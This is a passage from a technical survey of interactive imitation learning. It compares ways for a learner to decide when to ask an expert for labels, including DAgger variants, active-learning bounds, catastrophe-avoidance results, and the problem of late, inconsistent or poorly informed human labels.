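CRSAIL's reported saving of up to 96 per cent of DAgger's queries is for the whole run on the pendulum. Much of that saving comes from labels that DAgger collected after its policy was already good, which a user could also avoid by stopping DAgger earlier. Counting only queries made before the policy reached expert level, CRSAIL saved 89 per cent on the pendulum, 55 per cent on Pusher and 37 per cent on Hopper. The counts also exclude the initial demonstrations. On Pusher, these supplied 20,000 labels, to which CRSAIL added 495 and DAgger 2,000, so CRSAIL's total was only 7 per cent lower.

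CRSAIL performed worst on Hopper, where it used about a third more queries than ThriftyDAgger. Firouzkouhi and colleagues explain that the Hopper expert usually falls after a few hops, so the labelled states include failures as well as successes, and closeness to a labelled state is weaker evidence of safety. A threshold that is too generous can also stop learning early. On Pusher with α = 0.5, CRSAIL made few queries, but only 16 of 25 runs reached expert level. The study did not test random querying, so it does not show how much of the saving comes from choosing states by distance and how much from asking less often.

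### Asking during the run or afterwards

The gates differ in when they ask as well as in what they measure:

| Method | Score | When it asks | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger | Predicted difference from the expert | During the run | Takes control |
| EnsembleDAgger | Spread of the models, difference from the expert | During the run | Gives an action at every step, takes control if needed |
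| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty and risk | During the run | Takes control |
| RND-DAgger | Prediction error | During the run | Takes control for a minimum time |
| DADAgger | Spread of the models | Afterwards | Labels only |
| CRSAIL | Distance to labelled states | Afterwards | Labels only |

Handing control to the expert can prevent a crash, which matters for a real robot. But the expert must be ready to take over at once, and Biré and colleagues warn that this may be impossible or dangerous in a fast task. A gate that queries the expert afterwards can send all its queries in one batch, but it cannot prevent the failure, so it suits simulators and games better than lorries.

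The choice between takeovers and label-only gates also affects which states enter the data. With takeovers, the data can miss states the learner would have reached alone. Label-only gates leave the learner in control but select only some of the states it visits for labelling. DAgger's guarantee depends on the learner's state distribution, and in both cases the labelled states no longer match it.

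Suppose a gate selects 10 per cent of the states for expert queries and the learner is wrong in a fifth of these. If it is right everywhere else, its overall error rate is 2 per cent. If it is also wrong in a tenth of the other states, the error rate is 11 per cent, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the labels. For T = 100 and μ = 1, the bound on the extra cost is 2 in the first case and 11 in the second.

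The mismatch between the states the learner visits and the states it asks about may be deliberate. In the car-racing game, DAgger's data consisted mostly of driving straight ahead, and DADAgger's gate greatly increased the share of turns. This focuses training on difficult states, but it doesn't reveal the error rate on the states the gate skipped. If the learner instead asks about every state with at least a small probability, it can estimate that error rate by weighting each label by the inverse of the probability of asking for it.

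### Thresholds that move with the learner

A threshold that suits the first policy may not suit later ones, because networks often become more confident as they train, and a fixed limit on uncertainty then lets more and more mistakes through. But recalibrating can also go wrong. When Firouzkouhi and colleagues considered resetting CRSAIL's threshold from each new policy's rollouts, they found that the gate kept querying a nearly constant share of states even as coverage improved, so they set the threshold once. RND-DAgger partly avoids both problems by resetting its threshold before each round to a multiple of the average error on the labelled data, not on the visited states.

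*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold to the learner's actual failures. The learner is a robot that chooses among ready-made skills, such as picking up an object at a certain point. When it is uncertain, it shows the teacher its planned action before carrying it out. The teacher's verdict provides the gate with information about whether the plan would have failed, which is unavailable when a gate simply hands over control.

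The user chooses a target, for example a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning that the gate should catch 90 per cent of the robot's failures. The program then sets the threshold as follows:

1. Take the most recent uncertainty scores and verdicts.
2. Correct the older scores for the general drift in uncertainty since then.
3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty.
4. For actions the teacher did not see, draw an artificial verdict from this curve.
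5. Find the threshold that would catch the target share of failures, and take the median over repeated draws.

The gate also queries the expert at random with probability p, regardless of uncertainty. If the threshold alone catches a share g of the failures, the gate catches g + p(1 − g) in total. With p = 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the threshold has to catch 87.5 per cent. Without these random queries, there would be no verdicts on confident actions. At this rate, the gate would query the expert about the tightening bend once in five visits on average, even though all the models agree there.

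Luijkx and colleagues tested these steps on a model that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With a target of 0.9 and p = 0.1, the gate caught 89.9 per cent of the errors. Without the artificial verdicts it caught only 62.8 per cent, because most of the real verdicts came from uncertain cases and the threshold was too high. Without the correction for drift it caught 88.0 per cent, and most of the shortfall came early in training. The sensitivity and specificity in the paper imply that the gate also queried about 45 per cent of the digits that the model would have got right, whereas a random gate would have to query about 90 per cent of them to catch as many errors. The test was easier than imitation learning in one respect, because the model's answers did not affect which digits came next.

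The robot experiments did not have this limitation. In a simulator, policies learned to pick up and place objects in response to spoken-style commands, such as one to pack a named item into a box. The baselines were SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and an "active DAgger" that used the new gate without the other parts of the method. Luijkx and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task, each with 300 demonstrations. The gate stayed near its target of 0.9 on all four tasks. ASkDAgger's success rate matched or exceeded the baselines' on familiar objects and was clearly higher on unfamiliar ones.

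It also needed far fewer new demonstrations from the teacher, because the 300 included approved plans and failed plans that the teacher could relabel as successes at another task. For example, a plan that picked up the wrong object could become a demonstration of picking up that object. Active DAgger used the same gate, so these extra sources of data explain the advantage over it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the learner's plans than for the gate's choice of states.

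Whether the teacher saves effort depends on how much effort each type of answer takes. On a real robot that put bolts into a model engine, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds and demonstrating a new one took 7.0, or 37 and 40 seconds including sensing, movement and resetting. If approvals, relabelled plans and new demonstrations are all counted as equal effort, ASkDAgger needed more effort than the baselines during training on the familiar objects.

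The method also addresses confident mistakes during retraining, by giving the most weight to recent failures in which the robot's confidence was high. After a large change of task, this gave a higher success rate than sampling the old demonstrations evenly. But the method can only replay mistakes that a query has already uncovered, so it still needs the random queries.

### Asking only when the expert can help

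All these gates assume that the expert will know the right answer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, drop this assumption. Their learner is a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that carries out tasks on web pages, and the teacher is a larger one, GPT-4o. The learner attempts each task alone. If it fails, the gate estimates whether the teacher would succeed, using a memory of the teacher's earlier attempts:

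p̂ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The sum runs over the most similar past tasks, where yᵢ is 1 if the teacher's attempt was usable and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is larger for more similar tasks. The learner calls the teacher if p̂ is at least 0.35 on one benchmark or 0.30 on the other. It also calls if it has too little experience with similar tasks to judge.

Zhang and colleagues ran the learner through 125 tasks from MiniWoB, which involve short web chores such as filling in forms, and 150 longer ones from TimeWarp. Without teaching it completed 30 and 14 of them, while the teacher completed 84 and 73. They trained the learner with two methods, DPO and SimPO, which both make the teacher's successful attempt more probable relative to the learner's failed one. The gate alone had these effects, averaged over runs:

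| Tasks and training method | Completed without gate | Teacher calls without gate | Completed with gate | Teacher calls with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 | 87 | 38 | 70.5 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 | 76.5 | 42 | 55.5 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 | 105 | 39.5 | 82 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 | 97.5 | 46 | 73 |

The gate reduced the calls by 19 to 27 per cent, but the learner completed slightly fewer tasks in three of the four comparisons. To test the gate against random querying, Zhang and colleagues replayed 111 of the learner's failures on TimeWarp, of which the teacher could solve 40. The gate needed 45 calls to find 20 usable answers, compared with an average of 56.6 for random order. To find 35, it needed 84 calls, only 12 per cent fewer than the random average of 95.9.

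The gate's savings come entirely from avoiding calls in which the teacher fails, and GPT-4o failed often. With a stronger teacher, the savings would be smaller. The gate also directs help away from tasks that neither model can do, so those coverage gaps remain. Because the teacher restarts each task from the beginning, it provides a demonstration rather than labels for the states where the learner went wrong.

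## What can be proved about asking only some of the time?

Suppose the states are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the expert answers "left" below some unknown point and "right" above it. A learner that can choose which states to ask about can query the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, starting at 0.5. Each answer halves the interval, so ten questions locate the unknown point to within 1/1,024. If the learner instead gets labels for random states, the point could be anywhere between the rightmost "left" and the leftmost "right". That gap is about 2/n wide after n labels, so the same precision takes on the order of a thousand labels.

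A learner that can't choose the states can still save labels by not asking about some of them. Suppose a thousand random states arrive one at a time and the switch is at 0.5. The learner asks only when a state falls inside the gap, because it can infer all the other answers. It asks about 14 times on average and learns as much as if it had asked about all thousand.

The reduction in queries can disappear if an opponent picks the states. For example, if the expert answers "right" everywhere above 0 and the states are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each state falls inside the gap, so the learner has to ask or guess every time.

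In imitation, the learner can ask about the middle of the gap only if its own policy takes it there.

### The reduction to active learning

Active learning methods choose which examples to label, and they usually need a large supply of unlabelled examples from the target distribution. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, point out that in imitation this is the expert's state distribution, which the learner can sample only by asking the expert for the action at every step. Sampling states uniformly instead works badly. For example, a learner balancing a bicycle would ask about many states in which the bicycle is already falling and no action can save it.

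Judah and colleagues therefore give the learner a simulator that runs any policy and returns the states it visits, but no rewards. Their first reduction follows forward training, but the simulator supplies unlabelled states for each step and an ordinary active learner chooses which of them the expert labels. Their RAIL algorithm learns a single policy for all steps through a series of calls to an active learner. A practical version that pools the data did well in five test domains when the active learner accounted for how common each state was.

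Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, summarise the reduction in labels as from T³/ε to T log(T³/ε), where ε is the target error. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is a reduction from 100 million labels to about 1,800, ignoring constants. The 100 million figure is out of date, because Foster and colleagues' analysis of cloning lowers it by at least a factor of T, to a million or fewer.

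The logarithm also depends on the task, because it requires a bounded disagreement coefficient. This coefficient compares how often the remaining candidate policies can be wrong with how often at least two of them disagree. On the line, if every remaining candidate is wrong on at most 1 per cent of states, they disagree on at most 2 per cent, so the learner can ignore the other 98 per cent. In other classes, policies that are each nearly perfect may still disagree almost everywhere, and then active learning saves few queries.

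### Asking when plausible models disagree

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study a learner that meets states one at a time, in any order, and decides at each one whether to ask an expert, whose answers may be noisy. With two actions, left and right, a model f gives each state s a number between −1 and 1. Under the true model f\*, the expert answers "right" with probability (1 + f\*(s))/2. The sign of f\*(s) indicates the better action, and the absolute value of f\*(s), called the margin, measures how sure the expert is. At a margin of 0.5, the expert gives the better answer 75 per cent of the time.

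In round i, the learner does the following:

1. Predict fᵢ(s) with a regression method trained on the answers so far.
2. Find all models in the class whose predictions on the queried states are close to the learner's own. The limit on the total squared difference is loose enough that f\* almost certainly qualifies.
3. Let Δᵢ(s) be the largest difference at s between fᵢ and any of these models.
4. Ask the expert if |fᵢ(s)| ≤ Δᵢ(s). In either case, take the action that matches the sign of fᵢ(s).

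Suppose fᵢ(s) is 0.5. If Δᵢ(s) is 0.3, the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so "right" is the better action and the learner doesn't ask. If Δᵢ(s) is 0.6, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the learner asks. With high probability, the learner picks the better action whenever it doesn't ask. The practical gates described earlier have no such guarantee. Li and Zhang's guarantee for STAGGER limits only the final policy's shortfall, and STAGGER picks the state for each query at random.

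Let m_ε be the number of rounds in which the margin is at most ε, and |F| the number of models in the class. For every ε, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ ε · m_ε + log|F| / ε,

queries ≤ m_ε + E · log|F| / ε².

Regret here counts the learner's wrong answers beyond those of a policy that always picks the better action. In a state with a margin below ε, a mistake adds at most ε to the regret. In a state with a larger margin, a mistake requires a prediction that is off by more than ε, and the squared errors over all queries add up to only about log|F|. With 1,000 models and every margin above 0.2, the regret is at most about 35 and the number of queries is at most about 173 × E, however many rounds there are.

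E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of states in which every state can surprise the learner. This means that at each state, some model in the class differs from the true model by more than a fixed amount, although it nearly matches the true model on all the earlier states taken together. The fixed amount can be any value of at least roughly ε. For linear models with d weights, E is of order d. For a finite class, it is at most |F| − 1, which in the example would allow 170,000 queries. For the switch on the line, it is infinite, because the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on meets the condition however long it gets.

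If the states come independently from one fixed distribution, Sekhari and colleagues can replace E with a version of the disagreement coefficient, which is never larger than E. Their result for imitation still uses E.

### Selective queries in imitation

For imitation, Sekhari and colleagues use the same rule with a separate model class for each step. The reference policy always takes the expert's more probable action. Over N rollouts, the learner's total shortfall from it is at most of order

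T · (m₁ + … + m_T) + (T/ε²) · (log|F₁| + … + log|F_T|),

where m_t counts the rollouts in which the reference policy would have had a margin of at most ε at step t. The bound on the number of queries is the same, except that each logarithm is multiplied by the eluder dimension for its step.

Only the margins along the reference policy's own path affect the bound. This matters because a human driver may know exactly what to do in ordinary traffic but be unsure in a skid that only a bad learner gets into. The drawback is that the bound counts a mistake as a loss of up to T, even on tasks where mistakes are easy to recover from and μ is small.

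For T = 100, 1,000 models per step and margins always above 0.5, the total shortfall is at most about 276,000, so after 276,000 rollouts the average is at most about one point per rollout. If E is 10, the query bound at that point is 2.8 million, a tenth of the number of states visited. In tests on balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed as well as learners that always ask the expert, with significantly fewer queries.

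Sekhari and colleagues also prove that noise can make demonstrations nearly useless. On some tasks, any learner without queries needs on the order of 2^T demonstrations to come close to the reference policy, even though every margin is above 1/4. For example, an expert that picks the better action 75 per cent of the time gets through 20 steps without an error in only 0.3 per cent of its rollouts, so its demonstrations hardly ever show the later states of an error-free run. A learner that can query can reach those states itself and ask the expert what to do there. AggreVaTe fails on the same tasks because it relies on the noisy expert to finish the rollouts.

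This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' finding that queries do not help in general. They compare the learner with the expert's actual behavior, including its errors, while Sekhari and colleagues compare it with what the expert would do without noise.

### How few queries are too few

Suppose the expert answers "left" in all 1,000 states, and the class also contains 1,000 rival policies, each of which answers "right" in a different state and "left" in the rest. A label for one state rules out only one rival, so the learner can't be certain which policy is the expert's without asking about every state. The star number is the largest number of states for which the class contains such a set of rivals.

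Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner with low regret must make at least on the order of (star number)/ζ² queries on some task in which all margins are at least ζ. They describe a class of only 1,000 models on which a learner that makes fewer than 1,000 queries over a million rounds can have a regret of 1,000 or more. The result is for single-step tasks, which are imitation tasks with T = 1, so no general imitation method can avoid it.

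For many common classes, the star number and the eluder dimension are of the same order, so the upper and lower bounds nearly match. The line is an exception, with a star number of 2. Li proves that a version of the eluder dimension for policies is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. The threshold dimension measures how closely a class resembles the switch on a line. The star number matters when the learner picks from a pool of states, and the threshold dimension matters when an opponent supplies them.

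### When one mistake is final

A learner with a small average error can still be very likely to cause harm that can't be undone. If it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding such harm is about 0.004 per cent. The guarantees so far also assume that each rollout starts afresh, so that a car that crashes in one rollout can still drive in the next.

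Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their imitator acts in a single run that never restarts, and the expert may act at random. The imitator starts with a list of models of the expert and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every query. At each step it selects the top models, those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at least as high. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives that action, and queries the expert with the remaining probability.

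If two top models give "left" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the lowest values are 0.6 for "left" and 0.3 for "right". These sum to 0.9, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability, 0.1. If the models give "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator acts with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.8.

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator is, so it has zero probability of taking an action the demonstrator would never take.

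For events that are merely unlikely, Cohen and colleagues prove a bound. If an event within the first t steps has probability p when the demonstrator acts throughout, then its probability under the imitator, with the true model still among the top ones, is at most roughly

t²S / (log(t²S/p))³, where S = A · (24/w + 12) / α³

and A is the number of actions. S also limits the queries, since the cubes of the imitator's query probabilities add up to no more than S over the whole run. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often.

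In one example of the method, an assistant chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. For each request it picks four yes-or-no features, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the expert about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. About three steps in eight involved a request, so it queried the expert on about 4 per cent of requests.

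The theorems don't explain this success. With equal prior weights, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the limit on queries is too high to constrain a run of any practical length. The bound on unlikely events falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). In practice, the theorems guarantee protection only against things the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

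### Asking in unfamiliar states

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. This chance is the product, over T steps, of each action's probability of being safe. The learner never observes these probabilities. It can only ask a mentor, whose policy is fixed but need not be optimal.

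Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and a label in one section gives no information about the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least nine tenths of the sections have no label, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of those. The wrong action's average risk is 1 in 40,000, but over about 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 80,000.

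The positive result adds two conditions. The first, local generalisation, requires that copying the mentor's action from another state adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two states. The second requires either that the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the states are somewhat random. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the states can force on the best learner. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every combination of two actions.

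The algorithm runs a standard online learner that occasionally asks the mentor at random. Before following the learner's advice, the algorithm measures the distance to the nearest state in which the mentor took the proposed action, and it asks the mentor when that distance is above a threshold. Because the learner rarely makes mistakes and the distance check keeps each one small, the total added risk tends to zero as T grows.

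The follow-up *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to tasks with rewards. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Under some earlier definitions of regret, a learner in Hell counts as successful because all actions there are equally good. The paper compares the learner with the mentor's own run from the same starting state, and proves that the average shortfall and the share of steps with a query both tend to zero.

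How fast they do depends on n, the number of dimensions of a state. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas for avoiding catastrophe give:

| Dimensions | Steps with a query, 2024 | Added risk, 2024 | Steps with a query, 2025 | Added risk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 475 | 99% | 0.99 | 99% | 0.99 |

The last row is for the kart's screen, with one number per pixel. A good summary of the screen might need far fewer dimensions, and the algorithm only has to measure distances between these summaries.

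### What each guarantee takes for granted

| Guarantee | What the user must know in advance | What the program must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Judah and colleagues | The policy class and an accurate simulator | A series of ordinary active-learning runs |
| Sekhari and colleagues | The model class, how answers depend on the model, and a limit on the regression method's regret | A search through the plausible models at every state |
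| Cohen and colleagues | A list of models with prior weights, and a rough value of w to set α | The weights of all the models |
| Plaut and colleagues | The policy class and a way to measure distance, but not L | A weight for every policy in a finite stand-in for the class |

The computations in the last three rows are feasible for small or simple classes. The 2024 algorithm's stand-in for a class with a VC dimension of 2 can contain up to 170 billion policies when there are a million steps and the states are one-dimensional. Sekhari and colleagues' search is manageable for linear models, but a neural network would need an approximation, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

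All four guarantees weaken or fail if the expert is outside the class. Judah and colleagues extend their analysis to this case, but the exponential saving they cite is for experts inside the class. In Sekhari and colleagues' analysis, the learner can safely skip a query only because the true model is among the plausible ones. If it isn't, all the plausible models can choose the same wrong action, as the three kart models did at the bend that tightens halfway, and the learner won't ask. Cohen and colleagues hope that a close approximation to the demonstrator would be enough, but they don't prove it. In Gene Li's branching-tree task, where the expert was outside the class, the learner could need about as many queries as there were policies.

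Part of Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because the distance check doesn't depend on the policy class. With one-dimensional states, a million steps and L = 1, the 2025 algorithm sets the threshold at 0.001, so no unassisted action adds more than 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. But the number of mistakes is no longer limited. A hundred mistakes would add at most 0.1 to the total risk, while several thousand could make a catastrophe almost certain.

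## What if the expert's answers are late, inconsistent or based on hidden information?

DAgger's theory assumes an expert that can immediately give the right action in any state. A planning program or a trained network comes close to this, but people often don't. The way a system asks for their help can also make their answers worse.

### Labelling without the controls

People judge a steering command partly by its effect. They turn the wheel, see how the car responds and adjust. If the learner controls the car and the human only labels, the human doesn't get this feedback and has to imagine what each command would have done.

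*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared learning from human demonstrations with learning from corrections that people gave after the robot had acted. Ten students each taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four, starting with 20 demonstrations given with a game controller. For the human-centred policy, each student then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the robot-centred policy, which is DAgger with a human labeller, the student watched half-speed videos of the robot's own attempts, 20 in each of two rounds, and marked with a mouse what the robot should have done. With 60 rollouts in each dataset, the human-centred policies succeeded in about 60 per cent of tests and the robot-centred ones in about 40 per cent.

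Poor labels are one likely reason. Five of the students later drove the arm through five demonstrations each and then tried to give the same commands again with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. For extension, the mouse labels therefore account for only about 5 per cent of the variance in the students' original commands.

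The robot-centred data were also harder to learn. The robot's mistakes took it to places where it had to back up or change direction quickly. The policies' average error on held-out data was 3.4 millimetres of extension, compared with 2.1 for the human-centred policies. Such states can harm learning even if every label is perfect. In a simulation by Laskey and colleagues, an object had to move to a target and became four times heavier in a distant region that the expert never entered. The expert used a different linear controller in each region, but the learner could represent only one. Cloning matched the expert, while DAgger entered the heavy region, had to fit both controllers with one, and never converged.

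The study does not show how much of the 20-point gap came from each cause. It was also a small test of DAgger, with two rounds and ten people. The choice of model may also have mattered. In simulated grid worlds with perfect labels, robot-centred data helped linear policies but not deep decision trees. The students were training deep networks, so DAgger may have had little advantage to offset the worse labels.

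Random mistakes are less serious than systematic ones because they tend to cancel out. When Laskey and colleagues randomised the simulated expert's labels with probability 0.3, both methods needed more data but still reached the expert's performance. Errors don't cancel if, for example, a person always underestimates how far the arm will move.

### Delays and changes of control

DAgger can give the human some feedback by carrying out the human's action with probability β, but the human then controls the machine only at random moments. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people experience this as a lag in the controls and change how they steer. In aviation, a pilot's repeated overcorrections can make an aircraft oscillate.

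Delayed corrections can make a car swing from side to side. Suppose a driver always steers to remove the car's whole sideways deviation in one step. Without a delay, a deviation of one metre disappears after one step. If each command responds to the car's previous position instead, the deviation goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow.

The labels from the repeating sequence contradict each other. When the car is in the centre, the driver steers left half the time and right the other half. When it is one metre off, the driver makes either the full correction or none. A learner with squared loss averages these labels and corrects half the deviation at each step. Here the averaged policy happens to be stable, but it corrects less strongly than the driver intended.

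Switching control between the expert and the learner can also cause instability without any delay, even if each would be stable alone. Let x be a car's position error and y its heading error. When the expert is in control, the next x is 2y and the next y is 0. When the learner is in control, the next x is 0 and the next y is 2x. Either one removes any error within two steps if it stays in control. But if they alternate, an error can double at every step. For example, a heading error of 1 becomes a position error of 2 under the expert, then a heading error of 4 under the learner.

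In a driving simulator, Kelly and colleagues saw DAgger's policies become less stable in later rounds. Their schedule reduced the human's share of the actions from 85 per cent to about 44 per cent by the fifth round. They suspect that the apparent lag in the controls made the human's labels worse, but they did not measure label quality directly.

### Letting the human take over

Their alternative, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), makes a person the gate:

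1. The learner drives while the human watches.
2. When the human judges the state unsafe, the human takes control.
3. The human steers back to safety without interruption, and the system records the learner's observations and the human's actions during this time only.
4. The human hands control back.
5. After a set of rollouts, the learner retrains on the new labels and all earlier data, including the initial demonstrations.

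The human gets normal feedback from the controls, and each takeover usually involves only two changes of control. But the method needs someone who can notice danger and react in time.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All policies started from the same 10,000 demonstration labels and gained about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In roughly a kilometre of driving per method, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The researchers warn that this is too little data for firm statistical conclusions. The simulator results, from eight test configurations per policy, showed a similar pattern.

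Takeovers can also help calibrate a machine-operated gate. Kelly and colleagues used a set of networks as the learner and recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took over. They set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In the simulator, the final policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states where disagreement was above the threshold as in states where it was below.

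### What takeover data leave out

Suppose a kart begins to drift at step 40 of a 100-step rollout. The human takes over at step 45 and has it back in the middle of the track by step 55. HG-DAgger records ten labels, for steps 45 to 54. With DAgger, the human would have labelled all 100 steps without taking over.

The missing labels include those for steps 40 to 44, where the learner made the mistake. The next policy can therefore learn to recover from the drift without learning to avoid it. The data also omit the states the learner would have reached without the intervention. For example, the kart might have hit a barrier at step 50 and stayed against it for the rest of the rollout, and the expert would then have labelled those states with actions for getting away from it.

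These omissions do no harm if the new policy always recovers before it gets that far. But if it recovers from 95 per cent of its drifts and drifts 20 times in a rollout, the chance that it fails to correct at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With no human there to take over, the kart may then reach states that the human's takeovers always prevented.

As with machine-operated gates, the labelled states no longer match the states the learner visits, so we can't measure its overall error rate from them. Wang and Kantor point out that long takeovers make the mismatch worse, because the human's actions can carry the system far from the states the learner would visit.

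### Correct labels that the learner cannot reproduce

An expert often knows more than the learner can observe. In Kelly and colleagues' driving task, the learner received seven numbers, including the distance to the nearest parked car in each lane, while the human driver could see the whole road, including the parked cars beyond the nearest ones. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that a person's memory of earlier events also influences their choices, so they may act differently when the same state occurs twice.

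Suppose a kart track splits around a wall, and one of the two branches, chosen at random for each rollout, is closed. The human expert has a map that shows which one, but the learner's camera image looks the same either way. The expert steers −0.5 in half the rollouts and 0.5 in the other half, and every label is correct. The single prediction that minimizes squared loss is the average, 0, which steers the kart into the wall. Collecting more labels only brings the learner's prediction closer to 0.

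A policy that gives probabilities to actions can avoid the wall by choosing −0.5 or 0.5 at random. This would completely solve the problem if both branches were open, as with a bollard that has room on both sides. But here it leads to the closed branch half the time. Suppose hitting the wall or getting stuck in the closed branch costs 10, reversing out costs 4, and stopping at the fork to look costs 1:

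| What the learner does at the fork | Average cost | How it could learn this |
|---|---|---|
| Steers 0 and hits the wall | 10 | Cloning with squared loss |
| Picks a side, gets stuck if it is closed | 5 | Cloning with action probabilities |
| Picks a side, reverses if it is closed, forgets and picks again | 4 | DAgger |
| Picks a side, reverses if it is closed, takes the other | 2 | DAgger and a memory of earlier images |
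| Stops and looks first | 1 | Not from this expert's labels |

DAgger helps because its rollouts enter the closed branch, where the learner can see the barrier and the expert can label the way out. A human gate with the map could prevent the learner from entering that branch, because they would see the mistake coming and take over at the fork. The learner would do best to stop and look, but the expert never does this because it already knows which branch is closed. In the theory, hidden information makes the expert non-realizable.

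### An expert who changes

Experts can also change their minds about how to do a task. The training states may then have plenty of labels, but they are out of date. Gates that measure novelty or disagreement between models can miss this, because the states are familiar and the models all predict the old answer.

ConformalDAgger, from Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, uses the expert's latest answers to decide when to ask for more. It puts an interval around the learner's predicted action and adjusts the interval's width after each answer. In simplified form, the rule for the half-width q is

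new q = q + (γ/p) · (e − α).

Here e is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), α is the target share of misses, p is the probability of getting an answer at that step, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by p gives more weight to answers that are rare. With α = 0.1 and γ/p = 0.05, a miss adds 0.045 to q and a hit subtracts 0.005, so q stays level when one answer in ten is a miss. The learner asks for help when the interval is wide.

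Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that carried a cup to a goal. Besides answering queries, the expert volunteered answers at 20 per cent of the steps. When the expert switched to a new goal, their method raised the share of steps with an expert answer from about 20 to 60 per cent in the same round. With EnsembleDAgger, the share stayed near 30 per cent and the policies adapted more slowly. When the expert did not change, the methods performed about the same. Without the volunteered answers, a learner with a narrow interval would have little chance of detecting a change in the expert, because it rarely queries the expert.

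Old labels also slow the adjustment. If a state has 900 labels of 0 and the expert now answers 1, a learner that keeps every label needs 900 new ones just to move its average to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues kept only the latest 300 examples in the simulation. This lets the learner adopt new behaviour quickly, but it discards correct labels for rare states, which DAgger would have kept.

In a test on a real robot arm, a human gave 50 demonstrations of wiping a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes and later switched to a zigzag. The robot asked for much more help after the switch, and after retraining, its zigzag was clearer than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. The researchers compared the paths by eye.

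The method responds to disagreement regardless of its cause. At the fork with the closed branch, the expert's answers would keep falling outside a narrow interval, so the interval would widen and the learner would keep querying the expert. But the expert hasn't changed in this case, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

### Corrections on real robots

Recent robot studies try to make human corrections smoother or more useful. *CubeDAgger* combines the human's action with those of several learned policies at every step, instead of switching between them. It gives the human's action more weight when the policies are uncertain or their actions differ from the human's. The researcher tested this on a four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls with a net. An operator trained the robot from scratch in 30 one-minute episodes. The researcher repeated the training three times,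 and the resulting policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

With EnsembleDAgger, sudden changes of control made the robot hit walls. A version of CubeDAgger with rapidly changing noise shook the camera so much that the operator got motion sickness. The researcher stopped testing both alternatives after one training run each because they were too tiring, so the comparison is weak. Combining actions is also risky. Wang and Kantor note that if one action avoids an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, a simple average goes straight into it.

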